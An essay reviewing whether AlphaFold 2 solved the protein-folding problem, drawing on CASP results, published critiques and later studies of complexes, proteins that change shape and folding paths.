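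Zhou, Litfin and Zhan (2023) argue in *3 = 1 + 2* that earlier work had foreshadowed the success. Researchers had already learned to predict the angles along the chain and the distances between residues, and had built single networks that went from sequence to structure. Jones also says the ingredients were available. He thought universities lacked the computing power to run enough experiments and the means to work on every part of the problem at once, when a typical project had one postdoctoral researcher and one grant. His ten-year estimate was roughly how long he thought faster computers would take to make up the difference.

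## Was the protein-folding problem solved?

John Moult said in late 2020 that "in some sense, the problem is solved", as quoted in Nature's *After AlphaFold*. Kryshtafovych, Moult and CASP's other organisers explained that sense in their overview of the round the following year. They called the results "a solution to the classical protein folding problem, at least for single proteins". Further on, they limited the claim to "single, ordered, proteins", which excludes chains that never settle into one shape.

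CASP's organizers used two thresholds for "solved". After the 2018 round, they called the overall path of the chain essentially solved, which corresponds to a GDT_TS of about 50. The other threshold was a GDT_TS of about 90, which AlphaFold 2 reached at CASP14.

Lupas and colleagues agreed that the basic problem was solved for most proteins that fold, as long as the program had access to the databases of sequences and structures. But they described AlphaFold 2 as the first step on a new path, because a protein's sequence also determines how it folds, moves and recognises its partners.

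### Five problems and one word

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi listed five problems that people call "protein folding":

1. predicting the structure of a single domain
2. predicting the structure of a whole protein, which may have several domains
3. predicting the structure of a complex of several chains
4. predicting the main shapes that one protein can take
5. predicting the path by which a chain folds

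Each one leaves open whether the program may use related sequences, whether it must cope with bound metals and artificial amino acids, and whether an error of 3 ångströms is small enough or it has to be 0.5. AlQuraishi judged that AlphaFold 2 had solved a version of the second problem. He thought that, given related sequences, it could predict the structure of an ordinary chain to within 3 or 4 ångströms more than 90 per cent of the time, if the chain needed no partner or metal to hold its shape.

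He still called this a solution, because he distinguished scientific problems from engineering ones. Experts know what an engineering problem requires, even if the work will be enormous, whereas nobody knows how to solve a scientific problem, and finding out may take a year or a century. Structure prediction had been a scientific problem until CASP14, and his own mistaken forecast showed how hard it was to judge how far off a solution was. He thought the solution had turned the other prediction tasks into engineering problems, except for predicting folding paths and possibly for proteins with several shapes.

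On this definition, a problem can be solved even if the methods still fail on many proteins. AlQuraishi defended the word "solved" but half wished that nobody, including himself, had used it. His distinction can be tested. If he was right, predictions of complexes should have improved quickly once people applied the new methods to them, but there was no reason to expect the same of folding paths.

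### Accurate enough for what?

Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, objected on the blogging site Occam's Typewriter (2020) within two days of the announcement. He pointed out that only two-thirds of the predictions were comparable to experiment, and asked whether anyone would buy a satnav that was only 67 per cent accurate. He also pointed out that DeepMind could not have known exactly which predictions were accurate until it saw the experimental structures.

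Ten days later he deleted the joke. He explained that GDT_TS measures how close a prediction is, so one that misses the threshold may still be nearly right. Users can also look at AlphaFold 2's confidence estimates. When the CASP organisers compared these with the actual errors, the agreement scored 0.91 out of 1.

Curry's objection about drug design has held up better. He wanted atomic positions accurate to within about 0.3 ångströms before trusting a structure for that use. By AlQuraishi's figures, half of AlphaFold 2's predictions had an all-atom error above 2.1 ångströms. Like Curry, AlQuraishi doubted that drug designers would use the program soon.

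CASP has since tested a related task, predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report that AlphaFold 3 had a median error of just over 1 ångström at CASP16, the 2024 round. They suggest 1 ångström as a realistic standard for chemists choosing which compound to make next, and about half of the predictions met it. But the proteins were well-known drug targets, and many of the compounds contained fragments already in the archive. Predictions of how tightly the molecules bind were poor.

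In a letter to Science in February 2022, the structural biologists Peter Moore, Wayne Hendrickson, Richard Henderson and Axel Brunger wrote that the best predictions were about as accurate as experimental structures with a resolution of 4 ångströms, at which much of the chemical detail is lost. Henderson works at the same Cambridge laboratory as Ramakrishnan.

Helliwell, in *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues*, answered them with a test on an enzyme he had studied as a doctoral student in the 1970s. He took AlphaFold's prediction for the human version and refined it against X-ray data from the sheep version at a resolution of 2 ångströms. The remaining mismatch between model and data, called the R factor, was 21 per cent, which is typical for a structure at that resolution. The resulting map clearly showed a sulphate ion that the prediction lacked. He reckoned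 that such a prediction could have saved him about a year.

This doesn't quite refute the letter. Refinement moves the atoms to fit the data, so Helliwell showed that the prediction was an excellent starting point, and Moore and the others had already accepted that predictions could help experimenters. AlphaFold 2's training data also probably included the sheep structure, because crystallographers had published it in 1995.

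### Borrowing from relatives

Some scientists refused to call AlphaFold 2 a solution because it uses the sequences of a protein's evolutionary relatives, which are not available to a chain folding in a test tube. In reply, the CASP organisers compared accuracy on the hardest targets with the number of related sequences available. In 2016 and 2018 the best predictions were clearly worse for proteins with few relatives, but this pattern had disappeared in 2020.

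That result shows that a few related sequences were often enough, but not that AlphaFold 2 could do without them. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, ran the program without any related sequences and found that it generally failed on the CASP14 targets. On another set of 133 proteins, its predictions had an average TM-score of only 0.41. This score measures similarity to the true structure on a scale from 0 to 1, and values below 0.5 usually mean that the overall fold is wrong. The program can still predict the structures of some proteins accurately from a single sequence.

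Lupas and colleagues dismissed the objection as semantics. They have a point when a protein has known relatives, because a biologist who wants its structure has no reason to ignore useful data. But the dependence on relatives is a practical problem for proteins that have few known ones.

Curry similarly worried that a program that learns from the archive of known structures might struggle with folds that are rare there. CASP14 was somewhat reassuring, since three-quarters of the free modelling targets had a best score of 80 or more. The 2024 round provides less evidence on this point. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*, note that its successes were mainly for proteins with at least a distant relative of known structure. They advise caution with proteins that have no such relative.

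### The final scene without the film

Moore and the other signatories had a more basic objection. For them, solving the problem meant predicting structures "starting from first principles based on the underlying physics and chemistry", a standard AlphaFold 2 could not meet just by improving its scores.

Chen, Hassan and colleagues took the same side in *Protein folds vs. protein folding* (2022). They compared structure prediction to skipping to the last scene of a film, which shows how the story ends but not why. They also compared it to Mendeleev's periodic table, which arranged the elements correctly decades before quantum mechanics explained the arrangement.

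Their article gives a possible reason why learning from examples works so well. Folded proteins are built mostly from two kinds of segment, helices and strands. The enzyme lysozyme, with 129 residues, has about ten such segments. If each could be a helix or a strand, there would be 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, before counting the ways the connecting loops can arrange them. Chen and colleagues estimate that a domain has at most about 10,000 possible arrangements. The archive could then contain nearly every pattern a program needs, and the program could learn to recognise these patterns without modelling how a chain forms them.

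The CASP organisers traced the demand for a folding path to Levinthal's argument. They gave the usual answer, that a chain moving downhill in energy needs no special route. Protein designers have also made many new proteins without planning a path for them, and these proteins fold.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a program must simulate folding to predict its outcome, but it does not explain how folding happens. In a cell, a chain starts to fold while the ribosome is still building it, and some chains need helper proteins called chaperones. Diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's involve misfolded proteins. Folding@home's *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold’s advance* treats the route to the final structure as an open problem. Folding@home simulates protein motion on volunteers' computers, so it has an interest in the question, but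 AlQuraishi agreed and said that an answer might take five years or a hundred.

### Has AlphaFold 2 learned any physics?

A program built only to predict final structures might still have learned something about how proteins fold. Two research groups tested this in 2022 and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, examined the intermediate shapes that eight programs produce on the way to a prediction. They collected existing experimental data on how 170 proteins fold. Ninety of these fold in a single step, and the other 80 pass through a partly folded intermediate. For each computed sequence of shapes, the researchers recorded when contacts formed between the helices and strands. They classified the protein as folding in one step if the contacts all appeared at about the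 same time.

The programs did better than chance but no better than a simple rule based on the length of the chain. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation of the two groups scores 1, chain length scored 0.74 and the best program, RoseTTAFold, 0.67. The researchers had only one AlphaFold 2 run per protein, supplied by DeepMind, and could not calculate a comparable figure. AlphaFold 2 classified about 61 per cent of the proteins correctly, against 66 per cent for chain length.

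For a few proteins, experiments had shown which parts of the chain fold first. AlphaFold 2's intermediate shapes matched these experiments poorly in seven of the nine proteins compared, and the two exceptions were the smallest. Many of the intermediate shapes were also physically impossible, with atoms overlapping.

Roney and Ovchinnikov asked whether AlphaFold 2 can recognise a good structure. They suspected that the network had learned something like an energy function, a score that is best when a sequence is in its natural shape. If so, the related sequences only help the program find the right region among an enormous number of possible shapes.

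To test the idea, the researchers took 133 proteins, each with thousands of alternative structures of varying quality, called decoys. They gave AlphaFold 2 the protein's sequence and one decoy as a template, but no related sequences. They also hid the decoy's own sequence and most of its side chains, so that the program could not use them to find the answer. The program then produced a structure and two estimates of its own confidence. The researchers multiplied together the two estimates and the similarity between the output and the decoy.

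The final score had an average correlation of 0.925 with the decoys' true quality, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta, a hand-designed energy function. AlphaFold 2 had probably trained on many of these proteins, but it also outperformed every competing method when the researchers repeated the test with predictions from CASP14.

The two findings are compatible. Outeiral and colleagues tested whether programs could predict the path a protein takes as it folds, while Roney and Ovchinnikov tested whether AlphaFold 2 could recognise the final shape. The programs in the first study were never meant to imitate folding, so their failure does not show that AlphaFold 2 has learned nothing about which shapes are stable. Roney and Ovchinnikov acknowledge that they use "energy" loosely. A score can favour natural shapes without corresponding to any physical quantity.

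Some CASP14 predictions suggest that AlphaFold 2's calculation doesn't correspond closely to the physics of folding. Three of the targets hold zinc ions or haem, an iron-containing group. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of the binding sites correctly, although its calculation included neither zinc nor haem. In a physical calculation for the bare chain, nothing would have held those residues in place. The program had presumably learned what occupied sites look like from the archive of known protein structures.

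### Single proteins since 2020

Later rounds of CASP have supported the organisers' claim about single proteins. The best scores rose slightly at CASP15 in 2022 and hardly at all at CASP16. In their 2025 overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the experiments, since most predictions now match the experimental structures about as closely as experimental error allows. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues found that, for every target, at least one group predicted the correct fold, and they call the prediction of single-domain folds "nearly solved".

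These results describe the best prediction that any group submitted, so a biologist using one program will sometimes do worse. Large proteins are still harder. Of the 21 targets on which no group scored 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 residues.

One failure at CASP16 gives evidence about what the programs have learned. Target T1207 was a bird virus protein that experimenters had cut short. Most groups predicted that the end of the shortened chain would form a long helix, as it probably does in the complete protein. In the experiment, it folded back and joined a sheet. Yuan and colleagues suggest that cutting the chain changed its shape and that the programs, which are known to respond too little to cuts and mutations, missed the change. A method that worked from the physics of the actual chain should not have this weakness.

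In 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper "for protein structure prediction". David Baker received the other half "for computational protein design". The citation does not mention folding. Agard and colleagues had used the same term in 2022, when they declared the "protein structure prediction problem" solved.

### Complexes

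Most proteins work with others, but AlphaFold 2 as entered at CASP14 predicted only one chain at a time. That round saw little progress on complexes. Two years later, groups had adapted the new methods to complexes, and accuracy had risen enormously. We would expect this if the task is engineering, as AlQuraishi views it.

The next improvement was much smaller. CASP scores complexes by how well the predicted contacts between chains match the real ones, where 1 is perfect. The median of the best scores at CASP16 was about 0.8, only a little higher than in 2022, and the targets may have been easier. Abriata and Dal Peraro still consider the problem unsolved. Half of the targets had only partially good predictions, and more than 30 per cent were very difficult.

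The structures of antibodies bound to their targets are especially hard to predict. The two proteins have not evolved together, so their sequences don't record which residues touch. At CASP16, predictions were poor for three of the eight such complexes. The most successful group combined AlphaFold with an older, physics-based method that tries many ways of fitting the two surfaces together. Kryshtafovych and colleagues expect more such combinations, along with gains from new training data. If they are right, predicting complexes may still turn out to be an engineering problem, though progress would be slower than the jump in 2022 suggested.

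### Proteins that change shape

In Anfinsen's version of the problem, each sequence has one working structure. But many proteins have several, and in some, helices refold into strands when conditions in the cell change. Others have long stretches with no fixed shape. For these proteins, a single set of coordinates, however accurate, is at best a partial answer.

CASP began testing such cases in 2022, with mixed results. Several groups predicted an unusual rearrangement in which a single mutation makes two copies of a protein exchange parts. At CASP16, the assessors examined ten targets with more than one distinct shape, including some that contained DNA or RNA, and counted five partial successes. Only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was reasonably accurate. It was for a porin, a barrel-shaped protein that forms a channel through a membrane, and the archive already held distant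 relatives with a similar shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the state of the art "still very poor".

Researchers disagree about whether programs can predict alternative shapes or do so only when their training data included similar ones. CASP has not been able to settle this, because few suitable targets are available and most have some counterpart in the archive.

Continuous motion is harder still to predict. CASP16 included two versions of a bacterial protein whose two domains are joined by a flexible link of six residues. Groups could submit up to 1,000 shapes for each version and had to state how much of the time the protein spends in each shape. The assessors compared the submissions with two kinds of measurement, one sensitive to the angles between the domains and the other to the protein's overall size and shape. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both, and those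 that agreed best with one kind did not rank highly on the other.
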